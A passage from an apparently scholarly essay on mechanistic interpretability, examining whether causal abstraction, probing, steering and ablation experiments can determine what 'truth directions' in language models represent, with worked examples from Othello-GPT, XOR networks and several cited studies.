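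If we instead hold the periphery fixed, so that the statements are ordinary English and "Yes" means yes, the inverted interpretation of V looks much less plausible. It implies that V marks a true statement about Paris as false and the model then answers "Yes". As the proof guarantees, the results still do not contradict this interpretation, because the law "answer yes when V means false" predicts every answer. We need a rule about content to exclude it. One such rule is that a state means whatever is true of the input when the network reaches that state on the way to a correct answer. By this rule, + means "true" in the Paris case. But we cannot tell which answers are correct, and so cannot apply the rule, unless we already know what the statement and the answer mean. The interventions do show that the answer depends on V and not on some other state that varies with it.

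Even with the periphery fixed, testing only statements like those about Paris and Rome can fail to rule out a rival content such as textual endorsement. Intervening on V for the Great Wall and lightning statements does not rule it out either. Truth and endorsement differ only in which statements ordinarily lead to +, and setting V overrides the statement's effect on V. The last two columns are therefore the same in every row.

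Researchers can see the difference in the ordinary values of V without intervening, though the + for the Great Wall remains as ambiguous as before. Interventions on earlier layers could show how the model computed the +, but we would then have to interpret the states in those layers too.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Researchers usually propose an algorithm with several steps and test whether the network carries it out, rather than study one variable in isolation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, illustrate this with a task that psychologists give to children and animals. The input is two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" otherwise.

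A simple algorithm for this task uses the logical operation XNOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 otherwise. If A₁ to A₄ stand for the four objects, then

B₁ = XNOR(A₁, A₂), B₂ = XNOR(A₃, A₄), C = XNOR(B₁, B₂).

B₁ records whether the first pair matches, B₂ records whether the second pair matches, and C gives the answer. In a small network that Geiger, Harding and Icard built by hand, two hidden units correspond to B₂. Their values are max(0, A₃ − A₄) and max(0, A₄ − A₃), which are equal exactly when the second pair matches.

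Researchers test the correspondence with interchange interventions. They run the network on one input, called the source, and copy part of its internal state into a run on another input, called the base. They then make the corresponding change in the algorithm and compare the outputs.

| Run | Input | The two hidden units | B₂ | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 |
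| Source | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Base with the source's two units | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The second pair in the base input does not match, but after the copy the network answers as if it did. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such tests in which the network and the algorithm give the same output.

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if a suitable translation makes the two agree under interventions. Let L be the network, H the algorithm, τ the translation of states and ω the translation of interventions. The requirement is

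τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω translates. Running the altered network and then translating its state must give the same result as running the correspondingly altered algorithm. Trained networks seldom keep each step in its own group of units. For one network trained on the matching task, researchers found no such groups, but the algorithm fitted after they rotated the activations of a hidden layer.

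Geiger, Harding and Icard take the contents of the inputs and outputs as given, and ask only how the states in between get their meanings. If A₃ and A₄ represent two faces, B₂ represents whether the faces have the same expression. If A₃ and A₄ represented arrows, B₂ in the same circuit would represent whether the arrows point the same way. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues likewise fix the meanings of the input and output units in advance in a worked example. They then give the intermediate states their meanings "by stipulation", assigning a state that arises on some input the value that the algorithm's variable has on that input.

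The circuit shows why the inputs matter. Suppose the value 1 means "different" for both B₁ and B₂, and 0 means "same". Since

XNOR(1 − b₁, 1 − b₂) = XNOR(b₁, b₂),

the answer C still correctly reports whether the two relations are alike. No intervention on B₁ and B₂ can therefore show, from its effect on C, which value means "same". Only their connection with the inputs settles it, and only if we know what the inputs represent.

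### How a better fit removes errors

Geiger, Harding and Icard, following earlier work by Harding, set three conditions for a state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and the state must be able to misrepresent the property. Setting B₂ to 0 when the two faces match seems to satisfy the third condition, because B₂ then has the wrong value and the circuit gives the wrong answer.

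The third condition is harder to satisfy when a network makes its own mistakes. Suppose a network follows the circuit but treats the pair (1, 0) in the last two places as a match, so it gets 4 of the 16 possible inputs wrong. One natural description is that the network misrepresents that pair as a match. Another replaces B₂ with a variable B₂*, which is 1 when the pair matches or is (1, 0). The revised circuit predicts all 16 of the network's answers, while the original predicts 12. If we choose the algorithm that fits best, the state represents "matches or is (1, 0)" and no internal state misrepresents anything, even though four of the final answers are still wrong for the task.

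Researchers can make any mistake count as correct in this way. A truth direction that marks the Great Wall statement as true would be correct if it stood for "true, or about seeing the Great Wall from the Moon". The disjunction problem arises again here because researchers can always add such exceptions to the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest two reasons to prefer the original circuit. The larger system might treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it, in which case the original circuit describes an ideal the system moves towards. The original is also simpler, and simpler algorithms may predict better. They accept that intermediate states can misrepresent only if we sometimes prefer an algorithm that fits the network less well.

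If a feature moved towards the facts once the model had the means to work them out, that would be good evidence that it is a truth feature. *Believe It or Not* asked a reasoning model to reconsider implanted falsehoods, and the model rarely did. Simplicity counts against exceptions such as the one about the Great Wall, but textual endorsement is a single property that covers the Great Wall, lightning and every other popular mistake. If a direction follows the text systematically, the endorsement reading can be reasonably simple and more accurate than the truth reading.

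### When every algorithm fits

Causal abstraction also depends on which translations we allow. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if any one-to-one translation is allowed, then under mild conditions every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can.
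- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain how the result is possible. If every input leaves a unique activation, a sufficiently complicated translation can identify the input from the activation and compute the algorithm's variables. When the algorithm requires a different output, the translation can select an activation that produces it. The translation therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to preserve information about the input and respond to changes in its activations.

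Sutter and colleagues then trained translations of increasing complexity. On the matching task, they used a network with three layers of 16 units. Linear translations fitted the algorithm well in the first layers but much worse in the third. Complicated non-linear translations fitted it almost perfectly in every layer. They also reached over 80% interchange accuracy in networks with random weights.

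They also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on completing sentences such as "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, and uses it to choose the missing name. With non-linear translations, interchange accuracy reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. Only the two largest models had learned the task by the end of training. The theorem assumes a network that solves its task, so it doesn't cover these results.

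Some attempts failed. For an algorithm that copies the whole first object into an internal variable, accuracy stayed near 50% with every translation the researchers used. They attribute this to the limited capacity of their translations. The theorem guarantees that a translation exists, but not that training will find it.

A successful intervention on a truth direction is weak evidence if the method for finding the intervention was flexible enough. A non-linear translation might find a "truth variable" in a network that has learned nothing about the world. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) therefore treats causal abstraction as necessary for a valid interpretation, but not sufficient without other criteria.

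### Counting the interpretations of a small network

Restricting the translations does not always leave a single algorithm. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to examine exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations, including

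(A or B) and not (A and B)

and

(A and not B) or (B and not A).

Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms. The first has an internal step for "at least one input is 1", and the second has a step for "only A is 1". They searched for groups of units that matched these steps under interchange interventions and found 159 mappings with perfect accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

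They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding 85 parts of the network that could compute XOR without the rest. These parts had 45,543 consistent interpretations in terms of logic gates, an average of about 536 each. As the size of the hidden layers increased from two units to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks.

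These totals leave out interpretations that differ only by swapping the labels 0 and 1, which Méloux and colleagues ignored to avoid what they call trivial over-counting. An interpretation with three internal gates has 2³ = 8 versions if we may swap each gate's labels separately, so counting them would have multiplied the totals. An engineer who wants to know how the network computes XOR can reasonably treat the eight versions as one. But when the labels are "true" and "false", swapping them gives the inverted interpretation, and anyone who excludes it has already decided which end of the feature means "true".

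*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly concludes that even correct causal methods may recover many explanations of the same behaviour, but it also describes a case where intervening on single components leaves only one. More interventions can therefore help to choose between algorithms that work differently. They cannot separate the interpretations covered by the proof at the start of this section, because those do not differ in how the algorithm works.

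### One board, two readings

Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the board game Othello, shows how the choice of translation affects content. Two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that it traps in a line. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on 20 million random games, written only as lists of squares. It learned to predict legal moves with an error rate of 0.01%, although the training data didn't include the rules or describe the board.

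Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on more than 20% of squares, but the best non-linear probe was wrong on only 1.7%. They then altered the activations until the non-linear probe classified one square as holding a disc of the other colour. The model's predicted moves changed to those that would be legal on the altered board.

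Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, relabelled the discs on the same boards by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Black discs are therefore "mine" on odd-numbered moves and "yours" on even-numbered ones. Linear probes trained on these labels classified up to 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with about 75% for linear probes trained on black and white.

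Both readings supported successful interventions. Nanda and colleagues counted how many of the model's predicted moves were wrong for the altered board, including legal moves it missed. This is the average over 1,000 positions in which they flipped one disc:

| Intervention | Reading of the board | Average errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.72 |
| Non-linear | black or white | 0.12 |
| Linear | mine or yours | 0.10 |

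Nanda and colleagues take this success as confirmation of the mine/yours reading. But the black/white intervention worked almost as well, because on any particular move, changing a disc from black to white is the same as changing it from mine to yours, or from yours to mine. Anyone who knows the number of the move can convert either description into the other.

The two readings nevertheless differ about a single fixed direction. If a direction means "mine" throughout the game, it picks out black discs on one move and white discs on the next, so it can't mean "black" on its own. Choosing a translation here also means choosing a vehicle, because the black/white reading has to use a more complicated one that combines the direction with information about whose turn it is.

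Other evidence favours the "mine and yours" reading. Some of the model's attention heads, the components that gather information from earlier moves, attend only to the current player's moves, and others only to the opponent's. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) adds that working out the legal moves requires knowing only which discs are the current player's and which are the opponent's, not their colours. More recent work, such as *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), still uses this reading.

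None of this evidence rules out a permuted interpretation of the whole game. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the rules and the starting position unchanged. It also preserves the set of four legal opening moves, swapping C5 with F4 and D6 with E3. We could therefore take every move the model reads or writes to name the rotated square, and reinterpret its internal states to match. Every game would still be legal and every intervention would still have the expected effect. We reject this reading because we already know which squares the labels name.

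### Linearity, simplicity and generalisation

The usual way to avoid Sutter and colleagues' result is to allow only linear translations. A later layer of a network begins by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can easily use information that lies along a direction. A complicated translation may extract information that the rest of the network could not. In the Pythia experiments, linear translations fitted the algorithm well only as the model learned the task, which is how a good measure should behave. Sutter and colleagues find the linear hypothesis appealing for this reason, but admit that they cannot support this intuition with a formal argument.

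Researchers disagree about how often networks store information non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks that repeat sequences do use one. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Even if the linear hypothesis is correct, it cannot exclude the inverted interpretation of a truth direction, because replacing v with −v is a very simple linear translation. Linearity also does not favour truth over endorsement, because a network could represent either along a direction.

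Preferring simpler explanations has a similar justification. Networks that generalise well often seem to learn compact solutions, so a short description of the task may resemble what the network does. This is a good reason to reject a variable such as B₂*, whose definition includes a special case. But Méloux and colleagues found that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation of their networks. They also ask whether an entirely different explanation should be rejected merely because it uses one more unit. For a truth direction, the inverted interpretation is as simple as the ordinary one, since it only swaps "true" and "false" throughout.

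Generalisation is the most demanding of the three restrictions. When Sutter and colleagues used different names in the training and test sentences, their non-linear translations failed on the test set, apparently because they had fitted peculiarities of the training names. By contrast, Geiger, Harding and Icard describe work by Huang and others in which linear methods found internal variables that helped predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task. They compare this to a child who has learned to match shapes and faces. If the child really represents sameness, we expect it to match arrows too. Failure would suggest that the child's internal state represented sameness only within a limited range.

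Applied to truth, this restriction means that an interpretation must predict how the direction will mark new statements, including unfamiliar misconceptions. It can therefore distinguish truth from its rivals where the earlier tests could not. But it favours whichever interpretation predicts best, and if the direction repeats popular mistakes, treating it as a measure of endorsement predicts its marks better than treating it as a measure of truth. To say that such a direction still represents truth, we would need a reason to accept the less accurate interpretation, such as what training selected the direction for. The restriction also cannot separate the inverted interpretation from the ordinary one, because both predict the same marks and answers for new statements.

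### Recovering hidden causes up to relabelling

Researchers in causal representation learning, a branch of machine learning, have found a similar limit using a different method. They suppose that a few hidden variables, such as an object's position and size, produce complicated data, such as images. They observe the data before and after interventions on the hidden variables, and ask whether the data determine what those variables were. They often assume that the target of each intervention, meaning the variable it changed, is unknown.

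Let V₁, …, Vₙ be the hidden variables and Z₁, …, Zₙ the variables that a learning method recovers. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) states the usual goal as

Zⱼ = ψⱼ(V_π(j)),

where π is a permutation and each ψⱼ is an invertible function. Each recovered variable then corresponds to exactly one hidden variable, but the order and the scales may differ.

von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, proved that this goal is achievable under fairly general conditions. It is enough to have two different interventions on each hidden variable, each of which removes the influence of that variable's own causes, and to know which datasets form such pairs. They also proved that interventional data can do no better. For every intervention on the true variables, there is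 an equally simple intervention on the relabelled variables that produces exactly the same data. Buchholz, Rajendran and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing*, reach the same limit when the hidden variables affect one another linearly with Gaussian noise. They explain that nobody can resolve the ambiguity without further information, because nobody observes the hidden variables themselves.

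A rich causal structure can exclude many permutations, because the relabelling must respect the direction of each causal arrow. If V₁ causes V₂ and not the reverse, the two cannot change places, but they can if both cause V₃ and have no other connections. Von Kügelgen and colleagues also show that the strengths of the causal influences are the same in every equivalent solution. Causal structure cannot exclude a change of sign, however, because ψⱼ(v) = −v is invertible, so the inverted interpretation of a truth variable remains possible.

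Knowing which interventions share a target does not remove the ambiguity either. According to *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026), such knowledge is equivalent to knowing the targets up to a permutation of the variables. An experimenter who knows that five datasets came from turning one dial and five from turning another still has to find out which dial controls the temperature.

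A researcher who intervenes on a language model can see the activations and choose which direction to change, but this identifies only the vehicle, not the concept it represents. To use the theorems, we would treat the activations as the data and concepts such as truth as the hidden variables behind them. We do not know in advance which concept changes when we move along a direction, and if we did, we would not need the theorems to interpret it.

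Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, similarly argue that interventions on a language model cannot precisely determine a feature's meaning. Experiments identify only a class of hypotheses that agree on every interaction performed so far. In their view, determining the meaning requires counterfactual evidence about what would have happened on the same input under a different intervention. Such evidence could exclude some hypotheses, but not a permuted interpretation, because rerunning the same prompt in a deterministic network with another setting only gives the researcher one more value of f.

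Joshi and colleagues describe two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, that look and weigh the same, so only a magnet reveals the difference. For rival contents, the example suggests looking for a test that separates them. Joshi and colleagues apply the point to sentiment and topic in text. If the two always change together in the data, a method guaranteed to recover whatever varies will recover their combination, not either property alone. The same applies to truth and textual endorsement when the test statements do not separate them.

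## Steering and ablating truth directions

Changing a truth direction and recording the output cannot by itself determine what the direction represents. But it can rule out some candidates if we take the meanings of the model's inputs and outputs as given. For example, a direction that never affects an answer is probably not what the model uses to distinguish true statements from false ones. We can be less sure that a direction that changes many answers is used this way, because it might only make the model more likely to answer "Yes".

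### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) designs tests for three conditions on representation: information, use and possible misrepresentation. Geiger, Harding and Icard later adopted these conditions. Harding offers them as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a complete definition.

A pattern of activations carries information about a property if a probe can predict the property from it on new inputs. Testing whether the model uses this information requires an intervention that makes every plausible probe for the property less certain, while barely changing the output of probes for other properties. If the model then performs worse, it was using the information. Harding asks for several probes because nobody knows how the later layers read an activation. An intervention that makes one probe less certain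 may leave the information in a form that those layers can still use.

The requirement to leave other properties alone also helps researchers avoid misidentifying which information a model uses. Suppose a model has to fill the gap in "The man with the children ___ at us" and correctly prefers "waves" to "wave". Researchers remove the information about which nouns are singular, and the model loses its preference. If they also scrambled the information about which noun is the subject, that could explain the failure just as well, so they can't conclude that the model was using the information about which nouns are singular.

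Researchers test for misrepresentation by moving the activation towards the correct label and checking whether the output improves. Harding imagines a model that wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical because it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If this explanation is right, changing the activation so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make the model more likely to accept the sentence.

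The test for use can't be applied to a truth direction using only statements like those about Paris and Rome. Truth and textual endorsement have the same labels on these statements, so a probe for one is also a probe for the other. The intervention would have to both change that probe's output and leave it unchanged, which is impossible. Harding accepts that when two properties are too closely correlated to control for one of them, it may be indeterminate which one the activations represent. Adding statements like those about the Great Wall and lightning makes the test possible, at least in principle.

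Harding's test for misrepresentation needs a prior account of the model's task, because the result depends on how we score the output. Suppose a direction marks the Great Wall statement as true and the model answers "Yes", but steering towards "false" changes the answer to "No". If we score answers by the facts, the new answer is better, so the direction had misrepresented the truth. If we score them by agreement with the training text, the new answer is worse and there was no error to correct.

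### Steering, ablation and their controls

Let h be an activation, r a direction, and r̂ the same direction scaled to length 1. Steering with strength α replaces h by

h′ = h + αr,

and ablation replaces it by

h′ = h − (r̂ · h) r̂.

If h = (3, 4) and r̂ = (1, 0), steering along r̂ with strength 2 gives (5, 4), and ablating r̂ gives (0, 4). Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, while ablation sets every activation's component along r̂ to zero.

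Setting the component along a truth direction to zero can mark every statement as false instead of removing the model's judgement. Suppose true statements lie at 10 along the direction and false ones at 8, and later layers produce "Yes" above 9. Ablation moves both to 0, well below the usual value for false statements, so the model answers "No" to everything. Similarly, a linear probe p = σ(w · (h − μ)) whose weights lie along the ablated direction outputs σ(−w · μ) for every statement, which is 0.5 only if the average activation μ has no component along that direction. Researchers can avoid this problem by replacing the component with its average instead of zero.

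A change in the output means little without comparisons, and different comparisons rule out different explanations.

| Comparison | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| A random direction, with a push of the same length | Any push of that size has the effect |
| An orthogonal direction along which activations vary a lot | Any large change to the model's usual activity has the effect |
| A direction trained on a rival property, such as likelihood | The rival property has the effect |
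| Unrelated tasks | The intervention damages the model generally |

The first comparison is the easiest to pass. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, the cosine between two unrelated directions is typically about 1/√2304, or 0.02. Adding a random vector therefore moves an activation only about 2% as far along the truth direction as adding a vector of the same length that points in that direction.

A direction can pass such comparisons without representing anything about the input. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre et al., 2026) studied how Gemma 2-2B-it, a small Google model, formats data. The model always wrapped its output in a code block, marked by three backticks. The researchers built a direction that favours an opening brace over the backticks. Adding it in layers 20 to 25 removed the wrapping from every answer and left the answers correct. None of 100 random directions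 did this, nor did any of 10 directions built from irrelevant word pairs. These controls show that the effect depends on which direction is added, but this direction promotes one kind of output. A truth direction that passed the same controls might similarly promote the word "true".

### Making a model change its answer

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports an early steering experiment on truth. According to *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024), Marks and Tegmark moved activations along directions found by several methods. The mass-mean direction, which is the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones, caused the largest increase in the probability that the model would call a false statement true.

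Marks and Tegmark also controlled for the likelihood of text by training probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did badly on statements where likelihood is a poor guide to truth, such as negated ones. The model therefore encodes something relevant to truth besides the plausibility of text. But this control tests what a probe can detect, while the steering experiment measured whether the model called a statement true. A direction for answering "true" would raise that measure too.

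The same difficulty arises in Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, where the training procedure itself rewards the answer "Yes". They gave models short statements about cities, chemical elements and animals, and asked for "Yes" or "No" according to factual accuracy. They then searched for directions that met three goals:

- Adding the direction while the model reads a false statement makes it answer "Yes".
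- Ablating the direction while it reads a true statement makes it answer "No".
- Ablation barely changes its responses to unrelated instructions.

They looked for up to five mutually orthogonal directions at once. The cone spanned by these directions contains every weighted sum of them with no negative weights. If every direction in the cone changes the answers, they regard the whole cone as mediating truth. They tested this by sampling 64 random combinations from each cone. The table gives the average share of answers that switched with a single direction, with a cone of five directions, and with the cone of two to five directions that switched the fewest answers.

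| Model | Single direction | Cone of five | Worst cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 100% | 27.1% | 27.1% (five directions) |
| Gemma 9B | 100% | 97.3% | 97.3% (five directions) |
| Qwen 3B | 98.6% | 65.3% | 45.1% (two directions) |
| Qwen 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% (all equal) |
| Qwen 14B | 100% | 100% | 91.2% (four directions) |

The interventions did little general damage. On 200 everyday instructions, the average divergence between the models' word probabilities before and after ablation was at most 0.045, below the researchers' limit of 0.1. The method failed to find a meaningful cone for the sentiment of film reviews, so it does not succeed with every concept.

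A direction that makes the model say "Yes" would meet all three goals. Adding it to a false statement would produce "Yes", and ablating it from a true one could produce "No", especially if a value of zero along the direction lies towards the "No" end. It would also have little effect on requests to summarise or rewrite a text, which seldom call for either word. Yu and colleagues did not compare their directions with random ones from outside the cone, but doing so would not have ruled out this interpretation.

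Some evidence suggests that the direction does more than promote the English word "Yes". Changing the permitted answers to "true" and "false" made no significant difference. When any answer was allowed, the models sometimes replied "Sí" or "Nein" after an intervention. A direction for agreeing and disagreeing would still explain these replies.

Asking the opposite question would be more informative. Suppose researchers push the activation towards "true" while the model considers "Rome is in Brazil".

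| Question | Ordinary answer | After the push, if the direction stands for truth | After the push, if it stands for saying "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the statement true? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the statement false? | Yes | No | Yes |

In the prompts that Yu and colleagues list, "Yes" always goes with true statements, so their experiment covers only the first row. Even results for the second row would not rule out a feature for accepting the statement, whatever words express the acceptance. It is harder to say how such a feature would differ from a belief that the statement is true.

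In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) separated truth from "Yes" more effectively by telling a model which answer to give about each statement, so that it gave a true answer on one run and a false answer on another. They recorded the activation just before the answer and used 80% of the statements to compute the mass-mean direction from false answers to true ones. They then steered the model along this direction on the remaining statements and counted how often a true answer became false or a false one became true. The ranges below cover eight sets of statements on subjects such as geography, politics, science, films and company law. In some runs, the prompt also contained a relevant passage of text.

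| Model | Answers switched without a passage | With a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 71–100% | 100% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 98–100% | 100% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45–100% | 11–100% |

To see what this design does to a "Yes" feature, suppose that true answers differ from false ones by a vector t, and "Yes" differs from "No" by a vector y. For a true statement, the true answer is "Yes", so the difference between the two runs is t + y. For a false statement the true answer is "No", and the difference is t − y. If a share q of the statements is true, the average difference is

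q(t + y) + (1 − q)(t − y) = t + (2q − 1)y.

The "Yes" component disappears when half the statements are true, but 40% of it remains when 70% are true. With balanced statements, pushing along this direction also has to change some answers from "No" to "Yes" and others from "Yes" to "No", which a feature for saying "Yes" cannot do.

When Adarsh and colleagues told a model to give a false answer, they usually made it say something it would not otherwise have said. Another possible interpretation is therefore that the direction separates the model's preferred answers from those it gave only under instruction. On statements the model gets right, this distinction coincides with the one between true and false answers, so we would have to test statements it gets wrong to tell the two apart.

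Adarsh and colleagues also report only the best percentages they found across layers and strengths, and they don't compare them with results for random directions. The strengths ranged from 5 for SmolLM3 to 50 for Qwen3, using a direction of length 1. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) does include this comparison, and reports that steering along a learned direction for correctness changed a model's error rate while random directions had no effect. This rules out general disruption as the explanation, but doesn't establish which of the properties correlated with correctness the direction encodes.

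### Moving a premise

Schouten and colleagues changed how the model represented one statement and observed its representation of another, without measuring the model's answer. If a direction marks truth, marking a premise as less true should make its consequences less credible and the statements it contradicts more credible.

Their prompts came from school science questions. One asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The prompt then labels two premises as correct, that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there. Finally, it labels one of the two answers as correct or incorrect. The premises support "December" and contradict "June".

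The researchers shifted Llama2-13b's activations along a truth direction in layers 8 to 14, at the word marking the premise as correct and at the full stop after it. The size of the shift was the distance between the average activations of true and false statements. They then used the same direction to measure the probability the model assigned to the answer being true. Shifting the premises towards "false" lowered the probability of answers they supported and raised the probability of answers they contradicted. The largest change was about ten percentage points.

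The effect on each later answer depended on how that answer was related to the premise. A feature for agreeing would not easily produce this pattern, because a lingering push towards disagreement at the premise would lower the probability of every later answer. The later layers must combine the position of the premise with information about what follows from it.

Textual endorsement would explain the result equally well, though, because a text that rejects a premise gives less support to what the premise implies. The intervention also acts on the word "correct", so it may have the same effect as replacing that word with "incorrect". In that case the direction would represent what the prompt says about the premise, not whether the model takes the premise to be true. Another of the team's experiments gives this reading some support, since training OLMo-7B to follow instructions made the probes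 in its later layers more sensitive to whether the prompt affirmed or denied a premise. Schouten and colleagues suggest that such training makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even against its own evaluation.

Their probes also responded to premises that should have made no difference. For probes trained without premises in the prompt, a string of random characters or an unrelated statement put in place of a premise often changed the probability of an answer about as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises reduced these errors but didn't eliminate them. A direction may therefore take part in inference and still respond to much that is irrelevant to truth.

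### Directions that classify without controlling

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that pushing a model towards "true" along the most widely applicable direction favoured incorrect answers. If that direction represented truth and the model used it to choose answers, the push should have favoured correct ones. They collected true and false statements, including definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, fiction and ethics, along with cases in which a model lied to agree with a user. A single probe trained on all the data worked well on every kind.

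They then separated general directions from specific ones. They trained a probe on all kinds of statement together, removed its direction from the activations, and trained another on what remained. After repeating this to remove several shared directions, they trained a separate probe on each kind of statement. Each probe's direction classified its own kind well but was near chance on the others.

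To test the effects of these directions, the team asked Llama-8B 1,024 factual questions. For each question they compared the correct answer, a⁺, with an incorrect answer of the same type, a⁻, such as another person's name. They measured

D = log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻)

before and after steering at layer 15. The specific directions raised D by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. In terms of odds, the correct answer gained about 5% in the first case and lost about 7% in the second. The effects were largest when the model was already confident of the correct answer. The direction from cases of lying to please a user did more harm than the general one.

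Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction is a mixture of specific directions, and that only the specific ones affect the model's output. Such a mixture could classify every kind of statement even if the model doesn't use it. They add that the general direction combines factual truth and agreement with the user, while the test covered only factual knowledge.

Steering along the general direction raised the probabilities of both answers, but raised the incorrect answer's more, which would also fit a feature for giving a confident answer. Suppose the correct answer starts at 0.20 and the incorrect one at 0.02, and steering makes the model slightly more likely to give any name, adding 0.002 to each. The log probability of the correct answer rises by about 0.01 and that of the incorrect answer by about 0.095, so D falls by about 0.085. This is close to the drop that Ying and colleagues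 found, and it doesn't depend on which answer is true. A general increase in the tendency to answer does not explain the effect of the useful specific directions, which mainly lowered the incorrect answer's probability and left the correct answer's unchanged. But the changes are small, and the researchers report no results for random directions in this experiment.

Galeone and colleagues found a larger gap between how well a direction classifies inputs and how well it controls the model, although they studied whether a thing exists, not whether a statement is true. They asked Gemma 2-2B-it questions about real and invented places, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?" From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question perfectly. Adding the direction between their average activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers, although it should have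 made the model more cautious.

Other directions did reduce invention. One favoured cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". Adding it lowered the rate of invented answers from about 70% to about 40%, without making the model refuse any of the 50 real questions. The researchers built another direction from words typical of refusals, and it had a stronger effect. This second direction was nearly perpendicular to both the direction for cautious openings (cosine 0.12) and the direction between average activations (cosine −0.06). In these experiments, the only directions that reduced invention came from the weights that turn activations into words.

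The team narrowed the gap by rotating a detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. The model then refused 73% and 60% of two sets of 30 new questions about invented things, and wrongly refused 1.8% of questions about real ones. The rotated direction is 0.97 times the original plus 0.26 times a perpendicular direction that points towards refusal, so the smaller component could be responsible for most of the improvement.

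*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) gives more direct evidence that a direction can affect how an answer begins. Kazei asked 784 factual questions of Qwen3-1.7B, many about events after its training ended, and compared its refusals with its confidently wrong answers. Pushing the activation along a refusal direction could make the model begin every answer like a refusal, usually with a phrase starting "As". Only about a third of these answers became refusals, and the rest went back to answering the question. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, produced refusals at the same rate.

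A push in the opposite direction turned most refusals into wrong answers but left correct answers intact. Kazei concludes that the direction "gates the opening speech act" and not the knowledge behind it. A truth direction might similarly control whether an answer begins with "Yes" or "True". If so, researchers who record only the first word would see almost every answer switch without learning whether anything else in the model had changed. They could check by letting the model continue. If it says that Rome is in Brazil and then correctly describes Rome as Italy's capital, the push has probably affected only the opening.

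Kazei also shows why a probe for correctness needs its own controls. On the same model, a probe that used activations to predict whether an answer would be correct was only 2.4 percentage points more accurate than the best prediction from features of the question, such as its subject and expected difficulty. This difference was within the variation between test runs, so such a probe may mostly detect that a question is hard. For Llama 3.2 3B, a probe of this kind had an advantage of 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions.

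### Many vectors with the same effect

Even a successful steering experiment may not identify a unique direction. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that many different steering vectors act alike. For a small push v, the change in a model's output is approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, a table of how quickly each output changes with each component of the activation. If Ju = 0 for some vector u, then

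J(v + u) = Jv,

so v and v + u have the same effect. The vectors u that satisfy this condition form the null space of J.

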